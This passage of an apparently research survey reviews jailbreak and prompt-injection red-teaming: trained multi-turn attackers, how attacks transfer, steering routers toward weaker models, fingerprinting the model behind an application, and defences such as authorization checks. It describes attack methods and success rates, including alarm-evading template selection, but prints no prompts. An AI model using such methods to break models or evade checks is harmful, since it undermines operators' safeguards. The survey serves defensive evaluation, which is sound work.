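*Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares training targets more directly. It uses TRACE, a method for training attackers that hold a conversation with the target. The attacker, Qwen 2.5 3B, had up to five messages to get help with a harmful request.

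Ordinary reinforcement learning gives every message in a successful conversation the same credit. He et al. removed one earlier exchange at a time from such conversations and had the target answer the final message again. In 47% of cases, the answer was no longer harmful, so the removed exchange had mattered. TRACE gives more credit to messages whose removal has this effect.

The table shows success rates with one conversation per request, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The first row shows results for the attacker before training.

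| Attacker trained against | Success on Qwen 2.5 7B | Success on GPT-OSS-20B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 43.0% | 20.8% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.9% | 42.9% | 41.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5% | 80.1% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.0% | 51.2% | 78.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 84.3% | 87.4% |

We can estimate how much of an attacker's learning transfers to a new model by comparing its improvement on that model with the improvement of an attacker trained on it. Training on GPT-OSS raised success on GPT-OSS by 59 percentage points, and training on Qwen raised it by 22, or 37% as much. On Llama, the Qwen-trained attacker improved 33% as much as the Llama-trained attacker, and the GPT-OSS-trained attacker improved 62% as much. On Qwen, the attackers trained only on GPT-OSS or only on Llama each improved more than 90% as much as the Qwen-trained attacker.

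Attackers trained on a harder model transferred better, but they didn't work against every model. GPT-OSS and Llama seem to require different approaches, since an attacker trained on either did much worse on the other.

The team's analysis of the conversations points to one such difference. In successful attacks, the first message was openly unsafe 2% of the time on GPT-OSS, 14% on Qwen and 31% on Llama. The attacker could often recover from an early refusal on Qwen but rarely on GPT-OSS.

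The attacker trained on both GPT-OSS and Llama did at least as well on each as the attacker trained only on that model, but this ranking depends on the judge. The table uses the classifier that also provided the training reward. With that classifier, the jointly trained attacker averaged 87.1% over all three targets and the three specialists averaged 85.0%. When GPT-4o judged the answers, the specialists led by 80.7% to 77.7%, though the single attacker still came close to matching them.

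The table is much weaker evidence that joint training helps on unseen models. Qwen was the only one of the three models not used in joint training. On Qwen, the jointly trained attacker beat the attackers trained on GPT-OSS or Llama alone by only about 3 points. Those attackers did so well that there was little room to improve.

The reward also penalized single-target attackers, but not the jointly trained one, when the target refused a message. This penalty makes an attacker better on its own target and worse on other models. In a separate test, removing it raised a Qwen-trained attacker's success on GPT-OSS from 41% to 66%. Some of the single-target attackers' narrowness in the table therefore comes from the penalty rather than from training on one model.

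Results on Google's closed Gemini models avoid this problem. He and colleagues trained another attacker, without the penalty, on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 27B. It succeeded 68.8% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker trained on GPT-OSS and Llama reached 79.7% and 77.8%, although neither of its training models came from Google. This supports joint training, but GPT-OSS or Llama alone might also have been a better training target than Gemma. Training a separate attacker on each, without the penalty, and testing both attackers on Gemini would check this.

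Other work suggests that training an attacker against varied models helps it work on new models but doesn't guarantee that it will. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) attributes the strong results of an earlier attacker, Jailbreak-R1, on new models to its training across diverse targets. But on one of the three request sets He and colleagues used, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded 45.9% of the time against Qwen and only 2.5% against GPT-OSS. The attacker's capability also matters. In *MJ* (2026), attackers trained against Llama 3.1 8B transferred better to other models when they started from a stronger language model. GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, so much of its success in new settings may come from that model's general ability.

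### Why skill can transfer when prompts do not

Yin and colleagues conclude that their training produced an ability that transfers between models, rather than attacks specific to one target. Wallace and colleagues found attacks tailored to particular models. Both can be right, because an attacker can use the same method on a new model but write a different prompt for it.

An attacker can learn a method that works on several models even when the prompts it finds transfer poorly between them. In the first section's example, a different template worked best on each of three models. Suppose an attacker has learned to test all three templates on each new model and submit the best. With enough tests, its success rate averages 47% across the three models. If we replay each winning template on the two models where it didn't win, the average falls to 15%.

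Yin and colleagues' attacker transfers in a simpler way, since it never sees the target's responses. It carries over a style of writing, and each prompt is a new sample of that style. A single prompt often fails. On Gemini 3.6 Flash, the attacker broke 6.6% of the cases with one prompt and 21.8% within ten attempts. If the team had replayed one old prompt per case, they would also have found that attacks do not always transfer.

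GPT-Red and the TRACE attackers receive the target's responses, so they could carry over to a new model both a strong attack style and a way of adapting it. The published results don't separate the two. A test could run each attacker on an unfamiliar model under three conditions: with that model's responses, with another model's responses, and with none. Success without responses would measure the style. Any additional success with the model's own responses, compared with another model's, would measure the ability to adapt.

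Simpler attack methods also transfer between models better than finished prompts do. Zymet and colleagues moved their bandit from Mistral 7B to Llama 3 70B, where it still did much better than random choice. When Hu and colleagues replayed finished prompts from Llama 3 8B on GPT-OSS-20B, 7.5% worked. The same kind of attacker reached 47.5% when it learned directly on GPT-OSS-20B, though the scoring was slightly different. A red team that only replayed its stored prompts would have greatly overestimated how well GPT-OSS-20B resists this attacker.

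## Deployments that run several models

A service that runs several models gives an attacker several targets. The risk to the whole system may equal the attack success rate on its weakest model, depending on how messages reach each model.

If users choose the model from a menu, an attacker can choose the least robust one, so the system is as easy to break as that model. Adding a more robust model doesn't lower this risk. But the least robust model is often a small one, which may give poor answers even when a jailbreak works. That limits the harm from dangerous advice more than the harm from agents, since even a small model can forward a confidential file.

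Other services use a router, a component that decides which of several models answers a query. It usually sends easy queries to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If a share w of the attacker's prompts goes to the weak model, the system's success rate is roughly:

w × (rate on the weak model) + (1 − w) × (rate on the strong model)

An attacker who can push w to 1 is in the same position as a user who picks the model.

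A fallback model takes over when the main model is unavailable or when a check finds a problem. It may handle few messages in normal use, so its failures hardly affect the deployment's overall failure rate. Those failures matter much more if an attacker can trigger the switch to the fallback model.

In a chain of agents, each model passes its work to the next. One might read web pages, another write a plan and a third carry it out. If a single failure is enough to cause harm, every model adds to the risk, and the system can be easier to break than its weakest model.

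### A chain in which one failure is enough

Suppose an attack reaches all three agents in a chain, and their failure rates against it are 2%, 5% and 20%. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three resist is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 74.5%, and the chance that at least one fails is about 25.5%.

Failures may overlap because models share weaknesses. If every attack that breaks a robust model also breaks the weaker ones, the system fails 20% of the time, the same as its weakest model. If no attack breaks more than one model, the system fails 27% of the time, the sum of the three models' rates. Any other overlap gives a figure between 20% and 27%.

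The weakest model accounts for most of this risk. Halving its failure rate to 10% would lower the 25.5% to 16.2%, while making the most robust model perfect would lower it only to 24%. The three models' average failure rate is 9%, less than half the chain's lowest possible rate. That average would apply only to a system that sends each attack to one of the three models at random.

Overlap matters more in a chain of equally robust models. With ten agents that each fail 2% of the time, the system fails 18.3% of the time if the failures are independent, but only 2% if the same attacks break all ten.

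Shared weaknesses raise the risk when an attack must get past every model, as in a system that acts only if three models all approve. Suppose the models fail on 2%, 5% and 20% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.02% of attacks get past all three. If the failures overlap completely, 2% do, 100 times as many. Attacks that broke the most robust model in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena often worked on the others too, so the real figure for such a system is probably well above 0.02%.

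An average over models can also hide which ones are vulnerable. In Uchibeke's replay of the APort Vault attacks, the forged verification record worked about 15% of the time on seven models and never on the other seven, for an average of 7.7%.

### Steering queries to the expensive model

Most research on attacking routers has tried to send queries to the strong model, not the weak one. An attacker might do this to run up a company's costs or to get better answers than they paid for. In *Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025), Shafran, Schuster and colleagues tested four open-source routers that each choose between two models. Each router scores a query and sends it to the strong model if the score is above a threshold. The team set the thresholds so that roughly half of the queries would go to each model.

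They then searched for short strings that raise a router's score and put the same string in front of every query. The queries were ordinary questions from three benchmarks, including school mathematics. The table shows what share of the queries meant for one model went to the other, with ranges across the three benchmarks.

| How the router scores a query | Moved from weak to strong model | Moved from strong to weak model |
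|---|---|---|
| Compares it with past queries | 90–100% | 9–48% |
| Estimates how well each model suits it (matrix factorisation) | 78–100% | 67–78% |
| Uses a small text classifier (BERT) | 100% | 29–80% |
| Asks a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 73–95% | 1–5% |

The last column comes from a smaller test with strings designed to lower the score. Steering queries towards the weak model was less reliable, and it backfired on the Llama-based router, where 21–55% of the queries meant for the weak model went to the strong one.

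The figures in the table assume that the attacker can read the router's scores. Strings that Shafran and colleagues made for one router moved an average of 70% of queries from the weak model to the strong one when used on another router, compared with 94% on the router they were made for. Routers therefore share weaknesses, much as language models do. But telling a router in plain words that a query was complex mostly failed, so a method that works on a chat model may not work on the router in front of it.

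The team also tried the strings on three commercial routers, again to steer queries to the stronger model. On Unify, the strings moved 79–91% of the queries meant for the weak model to the strong one, and the total cost rose by a factor of 1.7. On NotDiamond, they moved only 15–21%, but this router already sent 82% of queries to the strong model. On OpenRouter, 9 of the 40 strings moved every query from Llama 3 70B to GPT-4o, which raised the cost more than eightfold, and the other strings had no effect. The companies may have changed their routers since these tests in 2024.

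One defence is to reject queries with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. In one test, this filter caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of normal ones. Researchers then searched for strings that raised the router's score and looked more natural. At the same threshold, the filter caught none of the queries altered with these new strings, which still rerouted 51–100% of queries.

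The team discuss other defences without testing them. A service could have another language model rephrase each query, but this would use up some of the money the router saves. The service could also watch for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, although an attacker could avoid this by opening many accounts.

### Steering harmful queries to the weak model

*RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four routers in both directions, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. It compared attackers who could read the router's scores with attackers who knew nothing about the router. On the Llama-based router, it also tested attackers who could see the router's internal calculations.

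On school mathematics questions, attackers who could read the routers' scores moved 86–99% of the queries meant for the weak model to the strong one. They also moved queries meant for the strong model to the weak one, with success rates of 71–95% on three routers and 10% on the Llama-based router. The researchers think adding odd text makes a query look more complex, which would explain why queries are harder to steer to the weak model.

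Only one of their experiments measured whether steering helps a jailbreak. It used 50 harmful requests, each sent plainly and in four jailbreak versions, for 250 prompts. These prompts succeeded 10.4% of the time on GPT-4o and 76% on Mixtral. The table shows the most effective steering attack on each router.

| Router | Moved from strong to weak model | Total share reaching weak model | Jailbreak success before steering | Jailbreak success after steering |
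|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 92.4% | 96.2% | 42.8% | 73.4% |
| Comparison with past queries | 44.8% | 72.6% | 45.2% | 58.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 67.0% | 40.4% | 50.8% |
| BERT classifier | 23.4% | 61.4% | 45.2% | 52.4% |

The formula for a router's success rate predicts the measured rate to within four percentage points for every router and attack in this experiment. For example, with 96.2% of prompts going to Mixtral, it gives 0.962 × 76% + 0.038 × 10.4%, or 73.5%, and the measured rate was 73.4%. The steering text therefore seems to have changed which model answered without making either model much easier to break.

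By the same formula, ordinary routing caused much of the damage. Even without steering, jailbreaks succeeded four times as often as on GPT-4o alone, because the routers sent half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral. The team chose that share when they set the thresholds, so it may be higher or lower in a real service. But any router that judges only how hard a query is will send some harmful requests to the weak model, even if the attacker doesn't try to steer it.

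Steering the router worked better with short, readable prompts than with long jailbreak templates, so an attacker may have to compromise between text that steers the router and text that breaks the model. However, Zhang and colleagues cite a report by the security company Adversa AI that a short added phrase could move harmful queries from GPT-5 to a less secure model. They didn't test GPT-5's router or any other commercial router themselves.

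The RerouteGuard defence is a small classifier that checks each query before it reaches the router. It compares the query with four normal ones, decides each time whether the two are of the same kind, and takes a majority vote. It was at least 99% accurate on altered and normal queries, and cut the success rate of attempts to steer the router from 86–100% to zero. Each check took about 9 milliseconds. However, it wrongly flagged about 4% of difficult but harmless queries.

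These results apply only to steering towards the expensive model. The team trained the classifier on simple questions and on strings meant to make them look complex, and never tested it on harmful prompts steered towards the weak model. The same three methods produced the training and test strings. When an attacker could use the classifier's internal calculations to search for new strings, steering succeeded 26–32% of the time. RerouteGuard is a promising way to control costs, but there is no evidence yet that it protects a service's weakest model.

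### When the fallback model decides

Routers can also send each request to the model least likely to answer it harmfully. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, built routers of this kind and tested them on published results from other studies. They assumed that an attacker could force requests onto a cheap model, making the system as vulnerable as that model, but they didn't attack the routers to test this.

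The researchers also studied systems that rely on a model to notice an attack. They used episodes in which an agent had read hidden instructions in a skill, a file that tells an agent how to do a task. The attack succeeded in 0.4% of the episodes where the agent remarked on the suspicious instructions and in 63% of those where it didn't. A service might therefore let the agent continue if it flags something suspicious, and otherwise give the task to a fallback model.

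An attacker who knows which model is running can choose the attack template that triggers the fewest alarms from it. Bhatti and Vaddina simulated this with published templates, choosing the template on half of the repeated runs and testing it on the other half. Switching to the chosen template cut GPT-5.4's alarm rate from 22.6% of runs to 3%. For the other four models, no available template lowered the alarm rate further.

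Fewer alarms did not always lead to more harm. Most of the models rarely raised an alarm, so the fallback handled 94–98% of tasks, and the rate of harm depended almost entirely on how well the fallback resisted the chosen template. With all the fallback models included, the attacker's choice of template lowered the rate of harm by 5 to 11 percentage points, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted nearly all the templates. Without that model, the same choice raised the rate by 2 to 9 points.

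The calculation combines old recordings and assumes that the alarm comes before the agent does anything harmful, so a live system could behave differently. It still shows why a red team should test the fallback with the attacks that would reach it. The fallback may resist a template that the main model fails to notice, or it may be especially vulnerable to it.

### Identifying the model behind an application

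Many applications don't reveal which model they use. An early study, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024), identified the model from its answers to eight fixed questions. A classifier chose among 42 model versions and was right more than 95% of the time, even when the applications had different hidden instructions and sampling settings. Asking a model for its name was unreliable, since several models wrongly identified themselves as OpenAI models.

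In *Invisible Traces*, Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025) found LLMmap less accurate in their own simulated applications, where it identified the right model about 74% of the time. A second classifier, which used only the models' answers to ordinary prompts, was right 79% of the time after ten answers. Combining the two raised accuracy to about 86%. Repeatedly asking the model about its identity worked only 32% of the time.

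The two studies used different test applications, which may explain much of the gap between 95% and 74%. Pasquini and colleagues hadn't published all of their hidden instructions, so Bhardwaj and Mishra wrote a new set. Mishra works for Repello AI, a company that tests AI applications. All the models in both studies are now old, so neither accuracy figure shows how well the methods would work on current ones.

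Knowing which model an application uses can help an attacker tailor an attack to it. But a router may send consecutive messages to different models, and in a chain one model may rewrite another's text. Bhardwaj and Mishra list both as obstacles to identifying the model. An attacker who recognises the model behind one answer still doesn't know which model will handle the next message, unless they can predict or steer the router.

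### Checks that do not depend on the model

A service can also limit the damage by checking an agent's actions with ordinary software. In APort Vault, Uchibeke ran the attacks with and without such an authorization check. When a model requested a payment, the check compared the recipient, amount and other details with fixed rules and blocked any payment that broke one. The check didn't read the conversation, so a forged verification record couldn't influence it.

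Without the check, 140 of 76,842 runs at Levels 2 to 4 ended in a payment to a forbidden recipient, compared with none of 69,297 runs with it. The second set is smaller partly because Uchibeke had no full-conversation runs with the check for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, two models on which the forged record had worked. When Uchibeke counted only attacks with results in both conditions, there were 105 forbidden payments without the check and none with it.

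The check allowed payments in 25,370 runs, so it didn't achieve this by blocking everything. It blocked 187 payment requests, 148 of them because of the recipient. Attackers therefore still persuaded the models to request forbidden payments, but the check stopped those payments.

None of the 69,297 runs failed, but the attacks came from only 790 contest sessions, so the result is weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs would be. Counting each session once, Uchibeke estimates that up to 0.38% of sessions could still produce a forbidden payment.

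The task was also very narrow. The agent had one payment tool in a simulated bank, and a short list of approved recipients was enough to define which payments were forbidden. A program that checks each recipient against the list will block payments to anyone else unless it has a bug or the attacker can bypass it, so the experiment mainly confirms that the check worked as designed. The experiment couldn't show whether an attacker had tricked an agent into an unnecessary payment to an approved recipient. It also included no ordinary customers, so we don't know how often the check would block legitimate payments.

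Uchibeke, whose company develops the check, also designed, ran and analysed the test. Counting payments leaves little room for bias, but it is harder to correct for the choice of a task that suits the check. An email assistant, by contrast, may have good reasons to write to someone new, so no fixed list could separate all good messages from bad ones.

Rules work this way only if software outside the model enforces them. Bhatti and Vaddina studied agents under four policies, such as blocking network access or asking the user for confirmation, and found no successful attacks in 130 episodes. But the recordings showed no sign that any software had blocked an action, so the agents may have declined to follow the attacker. Only 10 of the episodes allowed a fair comparison with undefended agents, and zero successes in 10 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to 31%.

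### Swapping and mixing models

A company that learns of a successful attack can replace the vulnerable model. Uchibeke argues that this would probably stop the known attack but give no general protection. The claim about the known attack fits the APort Vault results, where most successful attacks worked on only one or two models. Replacing the model is less likely to stop an attack in a setting like the Arena, where strong attacks often worked on several developers' models. A fine-tuned version of the same model is an even less promising replacement because it inherits many of the original's weaknesses.

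The second half is too pessimistic if the new model is more robust in general. Five of the 14 models in APort Vault made no forbidden payments at Levels 2 to 4. Nearly all the payments the 14 models requested were to approved recipients, which the rules allowed, so Uchibeke's objection that all of them often requested payments is weak. But the result may overstate the models' robustness, because the attackers had written their prompts for a different agent and couldn't adapt them to the new models. A company should therefore test a replacement with new attacks as well as the old ones.

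A company could run several models and choose one at random for each message, which in theory can make attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose a different attack breaks each of three models 60% of the time but never works on the other two. An attacker who finds the right attack for a single model succeeds 60% of the time, but if the service chooses randomly among the three, any one attack succeeds only 20% of the time. After five independent attempts, the attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success, compared with 99% against the single model.

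Real models rarely meet these conditions, because some are much more robust than others and some attacks work on most of them. Bhatti and Vaddina drew sets of five models from a group of 44 and compared ways of choosing among them for 393 harmful requests.

| How the service chooses a model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| At random for each request | 32.7% |
| A router that reads each request | 15.5% |
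| The safest of the five for every request | 10.6% |
| A perfect choice for each request | 2.9% |

Picking a model at random for each request produced three times as many harmful answers as always using the safest model. Picking the best model for each request did much better than any single model, so the models don't all fail on the same requests. Part of that gap is luck, though, since the best of five results is often good by chance. The router achieved little of the possible improvement and did worse than the safest model.

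The comparison slightly favors the single model, because Bhatti and Vaddina chose it as the safest using the same requests they tested it on. When they chose it using other categories of request, it answered harmfully 16.2% of the time, compared with 13.9% for a router tuned on those other categories. But the tuned router sent every request in a test category to the same model, so its advantage came from picking a better single model. Routing each request separately helped only when the test requests came from categories the router had been tuned on, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to those.

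Of the 44 models, the one that gave the fewest harmful answers also refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model, which is a drawback of using only the safest model.

A company can also combine several models' decisions, for example by taking a majority vote. This defends against an attack only if the models don't share the weakness it exploits. Zhang and colleagues had four routers vote on where to send each query. The attack still steered queries to the expensive model at least 99% of the time, because the same strings misdirected most of the routers.

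## Benefits and risks of red-teaming a whole model family

A developer that finds attacks on its own models can train later models to resist them. The best-documented example is GPT-5.6, a family of three models that OpenAI released in July 2026. Sol is the most capable, Terra is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-Red, the attacker they had trained by self-play, to write prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning.

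### How training on attacks changed GPT-5.6

The team held back some attacks to test whether GPT-5.6 learned to resist attacks it hadn't trained on. They ran GPT-Red's attacks several times against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the less successful half and tested it on the more successful half. They also held back one dataset from each kind of task, such as web search, and the whole domain of agentic coding.

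GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out sets, and 89% in the set where it did best. Some of the attacks counted as successful may be grading errors. The coding result is the most encouraging, because GPT-5.6 resisted most coding attacks without having trained on any.

In another held-out exercise, GPT-Red attacked several OpenAI models in the scenarios of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Its success rate fell with each new model, to below 4% on GPT-5.6. This figure isn't comparable with the 84% that GPT-Red achieved on GPT-5.1, because it is a share of attempts and the 84% is a share of scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's rate for Sol as 3.77%. At that rate, 20 independent attempts would have a 54% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, because some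 scenarios are harder than others.

The exercise left out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products, so a real attacker should do worse than GPT-Red did. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks that the team replayed from the Arena. The judge recorded one successful attack, but this was a grading error.

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red. OpenAI changed many things between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, and the team reports no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The closest thing to a control is a smaller experiment on direct injections, in which the team trained the same kind of defender against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that kept learning. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

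A model can also seem robust because it refuses more requests or is less capable. Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 for needless refusals and loss of general ability, and report that its normal capabilities were unaffected. They give no figures, so people outside OpenAI can't tell whether refusals rose slightly or ability fell slightly.

### What a developer's own attacker can miss

GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, on attacks spread over several messages and on attacks hidden in images. This may explain why, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol resisted prompt injections much better than GPT-5.5 but resisted jailbreaks spread over several messages only about as well. OpenAI is still changing the jailbreak test and treats the results as only a rough guide.

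A second problem is that GPT-Red helped to train GPT-5.6 and then tested it, although the test scenarios were new. A small attacker that Yin, Jin and colleagues trained after GPT-5.6 came out provides an independent check. It broke 18.3% of their test cases on Terra with a single attempt, compared with GPT-Red's 3.32% per attempt in OpenAI's test. The test cases were different, and Yin's attacker had trained against Terra itself. But a determined attacker would also train against the released model, which stays the same while attackers keep learning.

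The attacker also has to be strong enough. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested four of Google's Gemini models with attackers of different strengths. In its method, 16 copies of an attacker model work in eight teams, share notes and see one another's best attempts, with a combined limit of 320 attempts per scenario.

In all 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal is harmless. For example, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the attacker tries to make the agent record health measurements. The team chose such goals to test whether a model obeys instructions in its data, rather than whether it recognises danger. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded, with Google's protections outside the model switched off.

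| Model attacked | Gemini 3.6 Flash as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 3.8 Flash as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon as attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 30% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |

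Google would have recorded no failures on Gemini 4 Argon if it had used either Flash model as the attacker. It recorded failures in a third of the scenarios when Argon was the attacker and made the full number of attempts. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models fail on less than 1% of attacks replayed from the Arena, so a model can score nearly perfectly on old attacks and still fail often against a new one. Part of this gap may come from the harmless goals, which a model has less reason to refuse.

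Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that human testers may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that the automated attacker GPT-Red never tried. OpenAI still uses human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red.

### Testing each member of the family

OpenAI ran its main prompt-injection tests on all three GPT-5.6 models. In the table below, the first row comes from OpenAI's system card and the second from TechRepublic. The last row shows the results of Yin and colleagues' attacker after its final stage of training.

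| Attacks that succeeded | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks in search and function results | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| GPT-Red, indirect injection, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Yin and colleagues' attacker, within ten attempts | 7.3% | 45.0% | 93.8% |

Luna was the most robust of the three against GPT-Red and the least robust in the other two tests, though the GPT-Red rates are close enough that their order could be due to chance. The comparison in the last row puts Luna and Terra at a disadvantage, because the attacker had trained against both of them but not against Sol. Even so, a developer that tested only Sol would not have known that a small trained attacker could break Luna in nearly every case.

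Other tests covered only part of the family. OpenAI estimated how often Sol would produce forbidden content in ordinary use by having it write new replies in past ChatGPT conversations, but did not do this for the other models.

OpenAI tested the models less completely when it updated them four weeks later. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, covers new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT. The July versions stayed in use in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in ChatGPT Work, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" now meant two models. The new card gives only one prompt-injection score, for Sol on attacks in connected services such as email. Sol scored 1.000, but three earlier models had scored between 0.998 and 1.000, so this test can no longer distinguish between models. OpenAI reports that Luna also performed as well as earlier models but doesn't give its score. The card has no results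 for the harder search and function-calling test, on which the July version of Luna had done worst.

A developer with a single open-weight model has a simpler task but less room for error, because it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes one such model from the American company Reflection. Before the model was released, Gray Swan tested it with an automated attacker, the Arena's scenarios and a public contest, and another company tested its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

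### Dividing a testing budget

Suppose a developer has three models, expects to retrain one of them, and can afford 100,000 responses. It could divide them like this:

| Part of the plan | Responses | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared set: 400 prompts, 20 responses each, on all three models | 24,000 | Compare the models on equal terms |
| Matched attacks: an adaptive attacker with 15,000 queries per model | 45,000 | Find each model's worst failures |
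| Replay: 100 successful attacks from each model, 20 times on each of the other two | 12,000 | Find the failures that the models share |
| After retraining: 200 old prompts, 20 responses each, and a new adaptive attack | 19,000 | Check whether the old results still hold |

The division is only a proposal. Researchers have tested each part separately, but none seem to have run an experiment comparing different ways of spending the same budget on a model family.

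Developers already use shared sets of prompts to compare models, but the main weakness of these sets is that they can stop showing differences. In OpenAI's July results, the search and function-calling test still separated the three GPT-5.6 models, but the test on connected services did not. A shared set should therefore consist mostly of prompts that work some of the time, and the developer should replace prompts that no longer work on any model.

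Good evidence supports attacking each model separately. Kurakin and colleagues gave their attackers a set of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model, then attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash. The table shows the share of scenarios broken within 150 attempts.

| Attacker | Empty store | Strategies from an older Gemini | Empty store that grew during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
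| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The old strategies tripled the weaker attacker's success rate but barely changed the stronger one's. Both did best when they could add strategies that worked on the current target. Some of these new strategies may work on any model, but the team didn't try them on a second one. Either way, old attacks give a developer an easy starting point, but a strong attacker needs to learn from the model it is testing.

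Replaying attacks across the family takes little effort and can show which failures need a common fix. The larger models still need their own tests, because attacks found on a small model may succeed much less often on a larger one, as Hofer and colleagues' strings did.

How much testing to repeat after retraining depends on what changed. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the best template usually stayed the best when only the order of the post-training examples changed, but not after a new pretraining run. After a minor update, a developer could run the 200 old prompts first and skip the new adaptive attack if the results barely changed. The risk is that the old prompts can't reveal a weakness that the update introduced. A newly pretrained model needs the full set of tests.

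A developer could train one attacker for a whole model family and have it write new prompts for each model, instead of training a new attacker for every version. Yin and colleagues' attacker became much better at breaking a newer Muse Spark model after training on the previous one.

Splitting the budget equally among the models is also hard to justify. More robust models need more attempts, because successful attacks on them are rarer. But a cheap model may need extra tests because of how the product uses it. Sol's new safeguards against cyberattacks sometimes block harmless requests, so OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and Codex retry blocked requests on less capable models. Those models will receive an unusually large share of suspicious prompts. Their help may be less dangerous, which is a good reason for the arrangement, but OpenAI should still test them with the prompts that Sol's safeguards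 block.

### Three ways the work could backfire

**Attackers could use a published profile.** A table of success rates for each prompt would let an attacker go straight to the prompts that work best. Without it, the attacker would have to send tens of thousands of harmful requests to build a large profile, and the company could notice them and close the account. The usual reply, that anyone with access to a model can measure its weaknesses themselves, is true only of small profiles.

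Retraining makes an old profile less accurate, but it gives a model only limited protection. The strongest prompts in Chang and colleagues' experiment worked nearly as well on a new pretraining run. A reasonable compromise is to publish success rates for each model and type of attack, but withhold the prompts that still work. Buyers need the rates to choose between models. The rates also help attackers, but much less than the prompts would.

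Yin and colleagues trained their attacker, GPT-Red, only on OpenAI models, but it also broke models from several other developers. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that criminals can't use its attacking skills.

Withholding a specialised attacker mainly protects the most robust models, because criminals can already download attackers good enough to break weaker ones. Kurakin and colleagues also used three open-weight models as attackers, without any special training. These broke 85–91% of the scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash within 150 attempts, but at most about 3% on Gemini 4 Argon.

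Withholding an attacker also makes independent testing harder. Kurakin and colleagues point out that most developers of adaptive attackers share neither the code nor the attacker model, so nobody else can run them on a new release. The only open attacker they found to compare with theirs succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. Their own succeeded in 6, using GLM-5.3 as the attacker model and at most 25 queries per scenario. A company could keep its attacker private and test models that others submit, but its competitors would then have to trust it with access to their models.

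**Training on known attacks could leave other weaknesses in place.** GPT-5.6's jailbreak results and its failure rates of up to half on held-out sets are consistent with this. But its robustness also improved in agentic coding, where it had not trained on GPT-Red's attacks, which suggests it learned something more general than specific forbidden phrases. Both findings would fit if the model learned to distrust instructions in data, which helps against prompt injection in any setting but not against a user who asks for dangerous advice.

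The greater danger is that a developer stops looking for attacks once its own attacker stops succeeding. Wallace and colleagues report that as they increased self-play training, they kept finding new attacks that broke existing models. If they had stopped earlier, those models would have looked safer than they were.

### What the teams chose to release

| Work | Public | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
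| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | Test software and 95 attacks on Qwen | All other attacks |
| GPT-Red | Training method, results and example attacks | The attacker |
| Chang and colleagues' experiment | Code, model weights and a judge's label for each prompt | Responses |

The Arena's organisers gave each partner laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the British and American government institutes for AI security all the data (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Other developers can ask the organisers to run the full benchmark on a model.

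The 95 public attacks all worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. That made them the safest to publish but the least useful for testing a strong model. Some may still work occasionally on closed models, because the organisers reran each attack only once per model. An attack with a 5% chance of working on each of ten closed models would fail on all ten about 60% of the time.

Under this arrangement, the laboratories also miss some of the most useful attacks. Attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, but a competitor receives only those that succeeded on its own model during the contest. Dziemian and colleagues could also give each laboratory the attacks that worked on its model in the replay. This would reveal only the weaknesses that a competitor's model shares with the laboratory's own.

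OpenAI did almost the opposite, publishing how GPT-Red works and several of its attacks without releasing the attacker itself. Other researchers can learn from the method, though few could afford to repeat training on that scale.

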